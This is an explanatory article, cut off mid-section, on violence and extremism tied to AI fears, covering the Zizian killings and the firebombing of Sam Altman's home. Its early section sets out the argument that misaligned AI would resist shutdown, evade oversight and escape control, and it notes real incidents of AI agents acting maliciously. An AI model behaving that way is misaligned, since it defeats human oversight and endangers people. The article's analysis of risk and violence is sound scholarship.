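# Extremism and violence connected with fears about artificial intelligence

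## What are AI risk beliefs, and who else is hostile to AI?

Violence connected with fears about artificial intelligence (AI) is rare and recent. Prosecutors, mostly in the United States, have charged a few people with killings, arson or threats in cases where hostility to AI is a documented or suspected motive, or where the accused came from circles very worried about its dangers. The best-known cases are the attempted firebombing of the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, and killings that some of the Zizians, associates of the blogger Ziz LaSota, are charged with.

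Public argument about these cases has centred on AI risk beliefs, the view that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. People's confidence in this view varies widely, and many who are hostile to AI do not hold it.

### The argument that AI could cause human extinction

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at almost all intellectual work, including AI research itself, and they may succeed soon.
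2. Developers train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and no known method guarantees that a trained system ends up with the aims its makers intended. Researchers call a system with other aims misaligned.
3. Almost any aim is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and has more resources. A misaligned system would therefore tend to resist shutdown and evade oversight.
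4. A system far more capable than people could succeed at this, and people might get no second attempt.

The feared outcome is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) outlined how this might cause mass death, for instance through a biological weapon or an attack on the infrastructure that keeps people alive. People could also deliberately use an obedient AI to cause such a catastrophe, and many estimates of the danger include both possibilities.

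Much of the concern about AI risk depends on how fast AI improves. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three claims that are often confused in this debate. These are that AI can help with research, that better AI can help more, and that the process can become autonomous enough to sustain itself. Its examples of automated research and algorithm design support the claim that AI can help but do not establish open-ended self-improvement.

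Critics reject one or more of the steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some experts consider loss of control implausible, and it found that the systems of early 2026 could not cause it. Scribner noted that a system would first have to get much better at long-term planning, concealment and resisting shutdown, though AI agents had already acted autonomously and maliciously in some real incidents.

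### Who believes it, and how strongly

The belief is common among the people who build the technology. In 2023, hundreds of scientists and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, an announcement from the time, lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, and the heads of three leading companies: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

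Such warnings grew louder in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced his post with a count of 24 million views. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported that a senior colleague then put the chance of that outcome above 10%. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

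Individual estimates, which insiders call p(doom), range across almost the whole scale. Those collected by Scribner include 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 20% from Hinton. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI scientist, thinks doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These numbers deserve little weight as measurements, because Hinton himself said that anyone who offers one is "really just making a wild guess", and the speakers do not all mean the same event. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Amodei's often repeated estimate of 10% to 25%, which refers to something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization and includes harm done by people, organisations and states.

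Surveys are more careful, though few cover extinction itself. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly polls the same kinds of forecasters, asked in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of all people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the probability of such an event by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a panel of 272 experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm in the five years to late 2030. That figure includes much less deadly outcomes, since a financial loss of more than $100 billion would count as catastrophic even if nobody died.

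*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, and concluded that existential threat was not the leading answer. That is compatible with the forecasts above, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation this year. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled machine-learning experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that the least worried were the least familiar with them. This unfamiliarity might explain why they worry less, or researchers who find the argument for existential risk weak may not bother to study it.

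People who accept the argument draw opposite practical conclusions from it. Some work at AI companies, hoping to make the technology safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts that Musk, who calls AI a fundamental risk to civilization, has indicated that he joined the race because it would go on without him. The paper itself argues for a halt agreed among governments. Since the same belief can lead people to found an AI company or draft a treaty, it cannot by itself explain why someone commits arson.

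### The rationalists, effective altruism and the protest groups

The extinction argument took much of its present form in the rationalist community, a network devoted to better reasoning that grew up around the internet forum LessWrong and a few organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 and started LessWrong in 2009. MIRI spent years on the mathematics of keeping advanced AI under control and now campaigns for an international halt to its development. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), founded in 2012, taught the community's reasoning techniques at residential workshops. Yudkowsky is near the pessimistic end of the field. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* puts his estimate of the risk above 95%.

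Effective altruism is a separate movement with many of the same members. Its adherents try to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. They began mainly with global poverty and later made reducing AI risk one of their chief causes. Donors from the movement have funded both MIRI and CFAR. Some of the sharpest opponents of AI companies, including critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, object that concern with speculative futures such as human extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to labour rights.

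Neither community is a protest movement. Street protests came later, organised by two groups with similar names, whose history Goldman (2026) traced in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 to seek a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, and the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Its largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, whose March 2023 open letter calling for a pause inspired the group's name. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation with the same aim. Both groups work within the law, holding permitted demonstrations and meeting legislators.

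Stop AI goes further than PauseAI. It wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, and its members are willing to break the law openly and nonviolently to get it. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in San Francisco in 2024 after a quarrel in PauseAI over whether to break the law. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Police have arrested Reichstadter over protests at OpenAI's premises, and he also went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Stop AI says that it removed both founders in 2025 and that its present leaders are committed to nonviolence. PauseAI also rejects violence.

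### Other reasons for hostility to AI

People who are hostile to AI want different things, although news coverage often treats their hostility as a single backlash. A remedy that would satisfy one of them would not satisfy another.

Job loss is probably the most familiar complaint about AI. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, says he can picture driverless trucks running day and night on the motorway he now drives. A worker in his position has a grievance even if AI is safe and does what its owners intend. Slower adoption, retraining or compensation might address it.

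People often oppose data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs, because of local concerns about electricity bills, water, noise and land. A developer can end such a dispute by building somewhere else, but that would not reassure someone who fears human extinction, because a dangerous AI system is just as dangerous wherever it runs. Although these complaints are local, national politicians have given them a wider audience, and data centres became a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections of November 2026.

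Other motives concern power. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies violent opposition to technology, told Goldman that some people see AI as the tool of a "technological oligarchy": armies use it in war, employers use it to monitor workers, and the authorities use it to watch demonstrators. Rich companies and their owners are obvious targets for this anger. This view assumes that people control AI, which is nearly the opposite of the fear that nobody will.

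The most sweeping hostility to AI comes from people who reject modern technology altogether. They see it as one system whose parts all depend on one another, so they think reforming any single part cannot help, and many of them see AI as the culmination of everything they oppose. Anti-technology extremism is support for violence against that system or the people who build it. Lubrano distinguishes it firmly from campaigns to regulate or pause AI. Many people who fear extinction from AI are enthusiastic about technology in general, and *Pacing the Frontier*, a signed warning, opens with the hope that AI could make the future dramatically better.

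In practice, people often have mixed motives for hostility to AI. Ortutay and Sanders reported an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A large share must therefore hold both concerns. Few want AI abolished. Respondents in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) preferred slowing its development to stopping it. A burnt vehicle or smashed window at an AI company therefore reveals little about the culprit's motive.

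### Extremism, terrorism and sabotage

Extremism has no agreed definition. The scholar J. M. Berger defines it as the belief that one's own group cannot survive or succeed without hostile action against another. The British government's 2024 definition covers promoting ideologies based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aim to destroy other people's rights or overturn liberal democracy. An extreme forecast meets neither definition. Someone who gives humanity a 1% chance of survival and responds by writing to a senator is not an extremist in any useful sense, and the word is best kept for people who support violence.

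Radicalization is the process by which a person comes to accept or commit violence for a cause. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko treat acceptance and action separately, because most people who approve of political violence never take part in it, and some who take part have no developed ideology.

Terrorism usually means violence, or the threat of it, that aims to frighten a population or coerce a government for a political end. Laws differ over damage to property alone. The main US federal definition of domestic terrorism requires acts dangerous to human life, but a regulation on the duties of the Federal Bureau of Investigation covers force against persons or property. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 explicitly includes serious damage to property. The same fire in an empty building could therefore count as terrorism in Britain but only as arson under the American statute,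 unless it put someone's life in danger.

The purpose required by terrorism laws is also hard to prove when the target is a private company. In September 2025 a New York judge dismissed state terrorism charges against Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering a health insurance executive, because the evidence did not show that he intended to intimidate the civilian population or influence the government. An attack on an AI executive raises the same difficulty.

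Sabotage is deliberate damage to property or operations to stop an activity. Its defenders argue that only living beings can suffer violence, so breaking a machine is nonviolent. Opponents reply that a fire can kill a guard or firefighter nobody knew was there, and that wrecking people's workplaces frightens them even if no one is hurt. This reply applies more strongly to arson than to acts such as cutting a fence.

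Civil disobedience is open, nonviolent law-breaking by people who accept the legal consequences. Protesters who block a company's entrance and wait for the police fit this definition, but a saboteur who works at night and runs away does not, even if nobody is harmed. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who damages equipment in public and stays to face arrest is still acting nonviolently.

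### Three tests for each incident

Three questions about any incident need separate answers: what is proven, what motive is documented, and what link to an organised group exists.

A police statement or an indictment is an accusation, and is weaker proof than a guilty plea or a conviction, which establishes that the defendant committed the crime. Even a conviction may leave the motive unproven, because prosecutors in an arson case have to prove that the defendant set the fire intentionally, but often don't have to prove why.

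The best evidence of motive is what the person wrote or said, ideally before the act and in detail. Statements after an arrest are weaker, because a defendant may have reasons to change the story. The choice of target is the weakest evidence, because someone who fears that AI will cause human extinction, a worker who has lost a job and a person with a private quarrel can all target the same company. If there is no record of a motive, it should be listed as "unknown".

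An attacker's link to a group can mean that its leaders ordered the attack, that the attacker was a member, or merely that the attacker once used its public forum. The man accused of the attack on Altman's home had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years, but the group told Goldman that he was never a member. Observers disagree about whether a group's public warnings can influence attackers. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher critical of both protest groups, argues that apocalyptic talk can radicalize anxious young followers even without a call to violence. Lubrano thinks it is wrong to blame violent acts on the mere existence of such groups, and warns that ignoring their concerns can feed the resentment that leads to violence.

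## Who are the Zizians, and what are they accused of?

The Zizians are a loose circle of people around Ziz LaSota, a blogger who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 to work on the dangers of AI. Police and prosecutors link the circle to six deaths, three in 2022 and three in 2025. It has roughly ten known members, according to Courthouse News' *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns*.

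The people called Zizians reject the name and say they have no leader and are not a group. No court has convicted any of them of a killing. LaSota faces gun, drug and trespassing charges but no charge over any of the deaths. Two of the six dead, Emma Borhanian and Ophelia Bauckholt, belonged to the circle.

### The boats and the quarrel with CFAR

LaSota earned a degree in computer engineering from the University of Alaska Fairbanks in 2013, interned at NASA and did not finish a master's course in Illinois. She read LessWrong and Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter fan fiction, which teaches rationalist ideas through its plot, and went to California hoping to join the people trying to make AI safe. Her pen name comes from a character in the web serial *Worm*.

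Because housing in the Bay Area was expensive, LaSota decided to live on the water. *The Delirious, Violent, Impossible True Story of the Zizians* (Ratliff, 2025), a Wired article that gives the fullest account of the group's early years, describes a plan for a floating community of like-minded people. The group began on sailboats in the Berkeley Marina. In 2017 LaSota started recruiting for what she called the Rationalist Fleet, and the group bought a Second World War tugboat and sailed it from Alaska to a harbour south of San Francisco. They could not keep up with the repairs and eventually abandoned it.

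Meanwhile LaSota was falling out with the institutions she had come to join. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, tried to keep her out of one of its fellowships because of her strange beliefs and her behaviour at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. After more staff raised concerns, CFAR stopped inviting LaSota. She and her friends, several of whom were transgender women, accused CFAR and MIRI of discriminating against transgender women and of neglecting animals while claiming to work for the good of the world. They also alleged that donors' money was used to buy the silence of a former staff member who accused MIRI's leaders of sexual misconduct. No court has upheld any of these accusations.

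In November 2019 LaSota, Borhanian, Alexander Leatham and Gwen Danielson protested at a retreat centre in Occidental, north of San Francisco, where CFAR was holding an event. LaSota and Borhanian wore robes and masks, which frightened some attendees. A group of children was also staying at the site, and after an emergency call police wrongly believed that the protesters had guns. Officers arrested all four, then mistook a maintenance worker for a fifth protester with a hatchet and sent in an armed tactical team to evacuate the grounds.

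Afterwards, each side was convinced that the other was dangerous. The protesters accused CFAR's staff of lying to the police to provoke an armed response. They also sued Sonoma County, alleging wrongful arrest, excessive force, denial of medication and mockery of their gender, but the court dismissed the suit. An anonymous member of the rationalist community published a warning calling LaSota's circle a cult and naming it the "Zizians". The criminal case against the protesters lasted for years, and one of the four pleaded no contest to misdemeanours in 2026.

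### The deaths of 2022

After living on boats, some of the group moved into trailers and converted trucks on a lot in Vallejo, north-east of San Francisco. Its owner, Curtis Lind, had kept a boat in the same harbour and offered them the space. During the pandemic they allegedly stopped paying rent, and Lind sued them for it. He began to carry a pistol after one of the tenants allegedly threatened him with a knife.

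In August 2022, Borhanian reported that LaSota had drowned in a boating accident. LaSota was alive, and police encountered her three months later while investigating what happened to Lind.

On 15 November 2022, by Lind's account, several people attacked him on his property, stabbing him repeatedly and blinding him in one eye. Lind, who was 80, shot Borhanian and Leatham, killing Borhanian. Prosecutors charged Leatham and a second tenant, Suri Dao, with attempting to murder Lind and with murdering Borhanian. Courthouse News (2025) explained that the murder charge rested on the theory that the two attackers were responsible for her death, although Lind shot her. The law can hold people liable in this way when their violence provokes a victim to kill in self-defence.

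Richard Zajko, 72, and his wife Rita, 69, died of gunshot wounds at their home in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania, on the night of December 31, 2022. Police found their bodies two days later. The couple's daughter Michelle had got to know LaSota that year. In January 2023, police searched a Philadelphia hotel for a weapon they suspected had killed the couple. They found LaSota there and arrested her for disorderly conduct and interfering with the investigation. After her release on bail, she came to court in August 2023 but missed a hearing that December, and her current federal case arises from that absence.

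### The deaths of January 2025

Lind survived his injuries and was due to testify against Leatham and Dao. On 17 January 2025, somebody stabbed him to death outside the same property. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old data scientist, and allege that he did it to stop Lind from testifying. Lind's death has damaged the case against Leatham and Dao. According to Courthouse News, the prosecutor told the court that her back-up witness was 80 and losing his memory.

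Three days after Lind's death, on the other side of the country, Border Patrol agent David Maland stopped a car on a motorway in Coventry, Vermont, close to the Canadian border. Teresa Youngblut was driving, and Bauckholt, a German mathematician who had worked as a trader in New York, was with her. Bauckholt had become interested in the rationalists after a CFAR event in 2019 and had cut off contact with friends in 2023. Federal agents had been watching the pair for about a week because a hotel employee had reported that they wore black tactical clothing and that one of them carried a gun. The pair told agents they were looking for property to buy.

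Prosecutors say that Youngblut drew a handgun and fired at least twice, and that Bauckholt also tried to draw one. At least one agent returned fire. Maland and Bauckholt died at the scene, and Youngblut was wounded and hospitalized.

Two pieces of evidence tie the Vermont shooting to the other cases. Snyder and Youngblut appear to have applied for a marriage licence together, and investigators allege that Michelle Zajko bought the guns found at the scene. These links show that the accused knew one another, but not that anyone planned the killings jointly. No prosecutor has charged a conspiracy covering all six deaths.

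In February 2025 a landowner in Frostburg, Maryland, recognised LaSota from news coverage when she tried to camp on his property. He called the police, who arrested her and Zajko there.

### Where the prosecutions stand

The table gives the position as of early December 2026.

| Accused | Charge | Court | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teresa Youngblut | Murder of David Maland and related offences | US District Court, Vermont | Pleaded not guilty in September 2025. Prosecutors seek the death penalty. In September 2026 the judge set a further hearing for 23 November. |
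| Alexander Leatham and Suri Dao | Attempted murder of Curtis Lind, aggravated mayhem, murder of Emma Borhanian | Solano County Superior Court, California | Trial due to start in January 2027, after repeated delays and a suspension of Dao's case in December 2025. |
| Maximilian Snyder | Murder of Curtis Lind | Solano County Superior Court, California | Awaiting trial. |
| Michelle Zajko | Two counts of first-degree murder, for the deaths of her parents | Pennsylvania state court | Charged on 24 June 2026. Denies the killings. |
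| Ziz LaSota | Possessing firearms and ammunition as a fugitive from justice, with a maximum of 15 years in prison | US District Court, Maryland | Pleaded not guilty in November 2025. Judge ordered a competency evaluation in March 2026. Will represent herself. |
| Ziz LaSota | Trespassing, gun and drug offences | Maryland state court | Pretrial hearing in January 2026. |

The Vermont case has moved slowly. Keays (2026) reported in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* that the September hearing was the first in more than a year, and that Judge Christina Reiss said she was no longer willing to leave the exchange of evidence "unsupervised". Youngblut's lawyer, Steven Barth, had complained in July that the defence had received little evidence after 18 months. He was particularly worried about losing recordings that officers had made on their own phones, according to Vermont Business Magazine's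 *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026).

The defence also disputes the reason for the stop. Agents said a database showed Bauckholt's visa as expired, when it was current. *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (Elder-Connors, 2026) reported the defence's claim that agents knew the visa was valid and still tried to detain the pair for "alien smuggling". Barth questioned the "accuracy and forthrightness" of the officers' accounts (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). An unjustified stop would not by itself excuse shooting an agent, but the case depends heavily on officers' descriptions of a few seconds of gunfire, and no jury has yet heard the officers cross-examined.

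Questions about competence to stand trial have delayed two of the cases. Competence means being able to follow the proceedings and help with the defence now, whatever the defendant's state of mind at the time of the alleged crime. Dao's lawyer persuaded the California judge to suspend proceedings, although the prosecutor argued that Dao had a medical condition and was competent. LaSota's lawyer asked for an evaluation because LaSota could not follow the hearings and had accused the judge of belonging to an organised crime ring. In November, Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that LaSota would represent herself. American courts allow this only if a defendant is competent to stand trial, so the judge has presumably decided that she is.

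### What the accused say

Youngblut and LaSota have pleaded not guilty, and LaSota rejects the words "Zizian" and "cult". Zajko wrote a long open letter from jail in 2025, more than a year before Pennsylvania charged her. In it, she denied killing her parents and objected to newspaper accounts that described her friends as a murderous sect under LaSota's command. Leatham told a California court in February 2025 that the case was "a show trial to coordinate the genocide of transgender people", according to Open Vallejo's *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence* (2025).

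Danielson, whom nobody accuses of involvement in the killings, told Rolling Stone in April 2026 that she had cut contact with the others before the 2022 attack on Lind. If she did, at least one person at the centre of the group held many of its ideas for years and then left without violence.

Whether the group had a leader affects both its reputation and its members' legal liability. If LaSota directed the others, she could share responsibility for what they did, but if they were a few friends with similar opinions, each defendant's case stands alone. Prosecutors have so far acted as though they can prove only individual crimes.

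### The beliefs

Most of what is known about the group's ideas comes from LaSota's blog and from people who broke with her or opposed her, so these sources are better evidence of what LaSota thought than of what Youngblut or Snyder thought.

Much of it starts from timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in a 2010 paper of that name. The theory deals with choices that somebody else can predict. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin a victim, costing the victim $1 million, unless the victim pays $1,000. Once the demand has arrived, paying looks sensible because it is cheaper than ruin. But a blackmailer who can foresee this reasoning has a motive to make the demand. Yudkowsky proposed that people should choose as if they were settling the result of their whole way of deciding, including its result in the mind of anyone predicting them. A blackmailer who can foresee that someone would refuse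 to pay never makes the demand.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares worked through a blackmail case of this kind in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which presents a successor to the earlier theory. Their conclusion depends on the blackmailer predicting perfectly. Suppose instead that the blackmailer predicts correctly with probability *p* and makes the demand only when expecting payment. People who always pay face the demand with probability *p* and lose *p* × $1,000 on average. People who always refuse face it only when the blackmailer makes a mistake, and lose (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 on average. Refusing is cheaper only if *p* is above about 99.9%. At 99%, refusing costs $10,000 on average and paying costs $990.

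LaSota's circle turned this into something close to a duty never to give in. According to Ratliff and other reporters, they believed that anyone who submits to coercion invites more of it, so a person of integrity must resist every threat or injustice, whatever the consequences. This belief differs from the original idea in several ways.

Most obviously, a landlord cannot predict his tenants' decisions by simulating them. A reputation for resistance deters only people who know about it, and a border agent who stops a stranger's car knows almost nothing about how the driver will react.

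Another concerns what counts as a threat. A blackmailer makes a demand only in the hope that the victim will give in. Lind wanted his rent, and a landlord with a legal claim will usually go to court even if the tenant is known to be stubborn. In that case, defiance harms the tenant and brings no benefit. Refusing a demand also doesn't involve attacking the person who makes it. A theory about when to refuse demands is not a reason to stab anyone, and it doesn't address which aims are worth having.

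The second main belief was LaSota's theory that the brain's two hemispheres can be two different people, with separate values and even separate genders, and that either half may be good or evil. Neuroscience gives this little support. Surgeons have cut the connection between the hemispheres in some patients with epilepsy, and experiments on those patients show that the halves can then respond separately, but nothing comparable happens in an intact brain. The group also practised "debucketing", exercises meant to free people from social constraints so that they could pursue their own moral ideals. Someone who accepts the theory can see hesitation as interference from a bad half of the mind, and dismiss an objection without answering it.

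The theory also led the group to experiment with sleep. They tried to learn to rest one half of the brain at a time, as dolphins and some other animals do. In people, the attempt amounts to sleep deprivation.

Veganism was just as important to them. They gave full weight to the suffering of animals and regarded eating meat as a grave wrong that most people commit every day. Yudkowsky's circle at MIRI hoped to build a machine that would carry out human values. LaSota and her friends thought that human values permit mass slaughter, so they feared such a machine could be a disaster for every other creature. This is also why they directed so much anger at MIRI and CFAR, the organisations closest to them. An AI company might only be reckless, but these two claimed to act for the good of all and, in the group's eyes, had betrayed it.

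The rationalist idea of "heroic responsibility" also reinforced the group's sense of mission. In Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, it means that a person who sees a disaster coming must make sure it is prevented, and that telling someone in authority is not enough. This can be useful advice for a surgeon or an engineer, but it becomes dangerous when people believe that the disaster is the end of the world and that every authority is corrupt.

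### Explaining the violence

Most of the group's vocabulary came from the rationalist movement, as did its first recruits. From jail, Snyder dictated a letter of about 1,500 words to Yudkowsky, in which he described himself as a former follower. Yudkowsky declined to read it, saying that an audience "should not be a reward for crime". Many thousands of people have read the same rationalist essays and stories, but only about ten became Zizians, so any influence the ideas had must also have depended on something else.

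*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Brennan, 2025), an essay in the magazine Asterisk, draws on interviews with people from several troubled groups. Ozy Brennan, a writer who belongs to the rationalist community, argues that its founding essays seem to promise more than they can deliver. They suggest that people who master an art of clear thinking can join the few who shape humanity's future. Newcomers who find an ordinary social scene instead are open to anyone who claims to have the real secret. In Brennan's account, things went worst where members had cut themselves off from other people and spent long hours analysing one another's minds.

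The other groups shared much with the Zizians, including confidence in unusual ideas and a belief that their work might save the world. Members of some of these groups suffered badly, but none of the groups has been linked to a series of killings. The conditions Brennan describes can therefore be at most part of the explanation. Research on apocalyptic groups in general finds similar limits to such explanations.

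Isolation and lack of sleep probably did harm. A member of the circle killed herself in 2018, and an anonymous rationalist blamed her attempt to sleep with half of her brain at a time. LaSota wrote that the woman had not done it properly. *Before killings linked to cultlike 'Zizians,' a string of psychiatric crises befell AI doomsdayers* (Barba, Cassidy and Gafni, San Francisco Chronicle, 2025) reported that LaSota defended the practice to Salamon and cited the suicide as proof that it worked. Long sleep loss can cause confusion and hallucinations. But the evidence for these experiments dates mostly from 2017 and 2018, years before the first killing, and no public evidence shows that any of the accused was short of sleep when someone died.

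The crises that the Chronicle described extended beyond LaSota's friends. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor described her own psychotic episode in 2017 and breakdowns among people she knew, which she linked partly to secrecy and constant talk of a coming catastrophe. Young people who have moved across the country to join an intense community may also be vulnerable for other reasons, and neither account can separate the effect of the ideas from the effect of which people joined. None of the people in these accounts harmed anyone else merely because they had been ill.

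Salamon puts more weight on the group itself. She has compared its belief system to that of a doomsday cult, and a CFAR employee told the Chronicle that LaSota looked for recruits who were "extremely vulnerable and isolated". This fits Bauckholt and Youngblut, who both stopped speaking to their friends in the year or two before the shooting. But people can also withdraw from their friends by choice, and Salamon and her colleagues were in a bitter dispute with LaSota. Their organisation looks better if LaSota was a manipulator from the start. There is plenty of evidence that LaSota impressed and influenced others, but no charge against her has included evidence that she told anyone to kill.

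The members blame the discrimination they say they met at CFAR and MIRI and their treatment by the police in 2019. According to Open Vallejo, Leatham was a promising mathematics student whose life began to unravel with her arrest at Occidental. Borhanian's death was another grievance. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *From NASA intern to national fugitive* (2025) that LaSota and Zajko had bonded over "mutual grief and desire for justice" after she died. The group's sense of injustice may be sincere, but its belief that CFAR deliberately set armed police on them remains unproven and may be false. The protesters were right that the police response was out of proportion, since nobody at Occidental had a gun.

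Police encounters also affected the course of events. Arrests in 2019 and 2023 left LaSota with outstanding warrants and reasons to hide, and the last two deaths followed a roadside stop that neither side had planned as an attack. If Maland had not pulled over that car, there might have been no shooting that day. The stop explains why the shooting happened when it did better than it explains why anyone responded by opening fire, because border agents stop many cars and very few drivers shoot.

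If the prosecutors are right about the facts, the most plausible account combines the quarrels with the doctrine. Disputes over rent, an arrest or a traffic stop usually end with somebody backing down. People who believe that backing down is a moral failure, trust no institution to settle the matter and have few friends outside the group lack the usual ways to end a dispute. Each clash then leaves them with more enemies and another grievance. This account best fits the 2022 attack on Lind. It explains much less about the Zajkos' deaths, because investigators have not published a clear motive.

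### How much of it was about AI?

News reports often call the Zizians an anti-AI group, and concern about AI did bring them together. LaSota went to California because of AI, and most of the people in this story would probably never have met without the community that had formed around AI risk beliefs. The belief that the future of all sentient life was at stake also made compromise with MIRI or CFAR harder to accept.

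None of the four people outside the group who died was building AI. Lind was a landlord and later a witness, the Zajkos were a member's parents, and Maland was an officer making a stop. Nobody has produced a message or statement in which any of the accused said that killing them would make AI safer, and it is difficult to see how it could have. Even the 2019 protest targeted an organisation whose staff shared the fear of AI. Violence against AI developers would at least follow from that fear by recognisable, if mistaken, reasoning, but no such reasoning connects the fear to these killings.

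The killing of Lind is the clearest example of a death whose alleged motive is unrelated to fear of AI. Prosecutors allege that Snyder killed him to stop him from testifying as a witness. Unless the trials produce new evidence, none of the six deaths should be counted as killings motivated by fear of AI.

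## What happened in the attack on Sam Altman's home?

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, and about 80 minutes later a man tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. Neither incident injured anyone. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from the Houston area of Texas, who has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and other state charges. Police say they found him carrying a written explanation of the attack, and it concerned human extinction. This differs from the Zizian cases, in which no document ties the killings to AI.

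### The morning of 10 April

FBI agent Alexis Villalobos gave the most detailed official account in *Criminal Complaint* (2026), a statement sworn three days after the attack. Agents write such statements to persuade a judge that there are grounds for an arrest, and include only the facts needed to do so.

According to Villalobos, Moreno-Gama threw a lit incendiary device at two neighbouring houses, both owned by Altman, at about 3:37 a.m. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and he ran away. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) reported that security staff put the fire out. Altman wrote that the device had bounced off the house, while Villalobos mentioned a fire only at the gate.

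Around 5:00 a.m. Moreno-Gama arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security guards told investigators that he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and reported finding more incendiary devices, a jug of fuel, a lighter and the document. Cameras recorded both scenes, and Villalobos wrote that the same man appeared to be in both recordings.

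Altman responded with a blog post. He wrote that people's fear of AI was valid, asked the industry to tone down its rhetoric, and connected the attack with a critical profile of him that the New Yorker had just published. He called the profile "incendiary" but later withdrew the word, saying it was a bad choice on a tough day. No public evidence links the profile to the attack, and Moreno-Gama had been writing about extinction for months before the profile appeared. The post also added to an argument over whose words had inspired the attack. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* pointed out that Altman himself had long described AI as a threat to human existence.

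### The document

According to Villalobos, the document had three parts. The first was titled "Your Last Warning" and bore Moreno-Gama's name. In it, the author said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he had to set an example because he was urging others to commit such crimes. He also listed names and addresses of people who appeared to be directors, chief executives and investors of AI companies. The second part discussed the danger that AI poses to humanity. The third was a letter telling Altman, if he survived, to take his survival as a divine sign and redeem himself. Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a similar version of the document to people at his former college on the day of the attack.

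The author did not know whether Altman would live, so he probably wrote the text before the attack. That makes it much better evidence of motive than an explanation given after an arrest.

The public knows the document only through the government's description and a few quoted lines. In April, FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home charged* noted that the authorities had not released the rest. Villalobos summarised the part about extinction in a single sentence. It is therefore unclear how likely Moreno-Gama thought extinction was, how soon he expected it, or how he thought killing one executive would prevent it, since OpenAI and its competitors would presumably have carried on. His appeal to others suggests that he saw the attack as the start of a campaign. Federal prosecutors read it that way, saying in the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District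 of California's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he had asked people to join his movement.

### What he wrote before the attack

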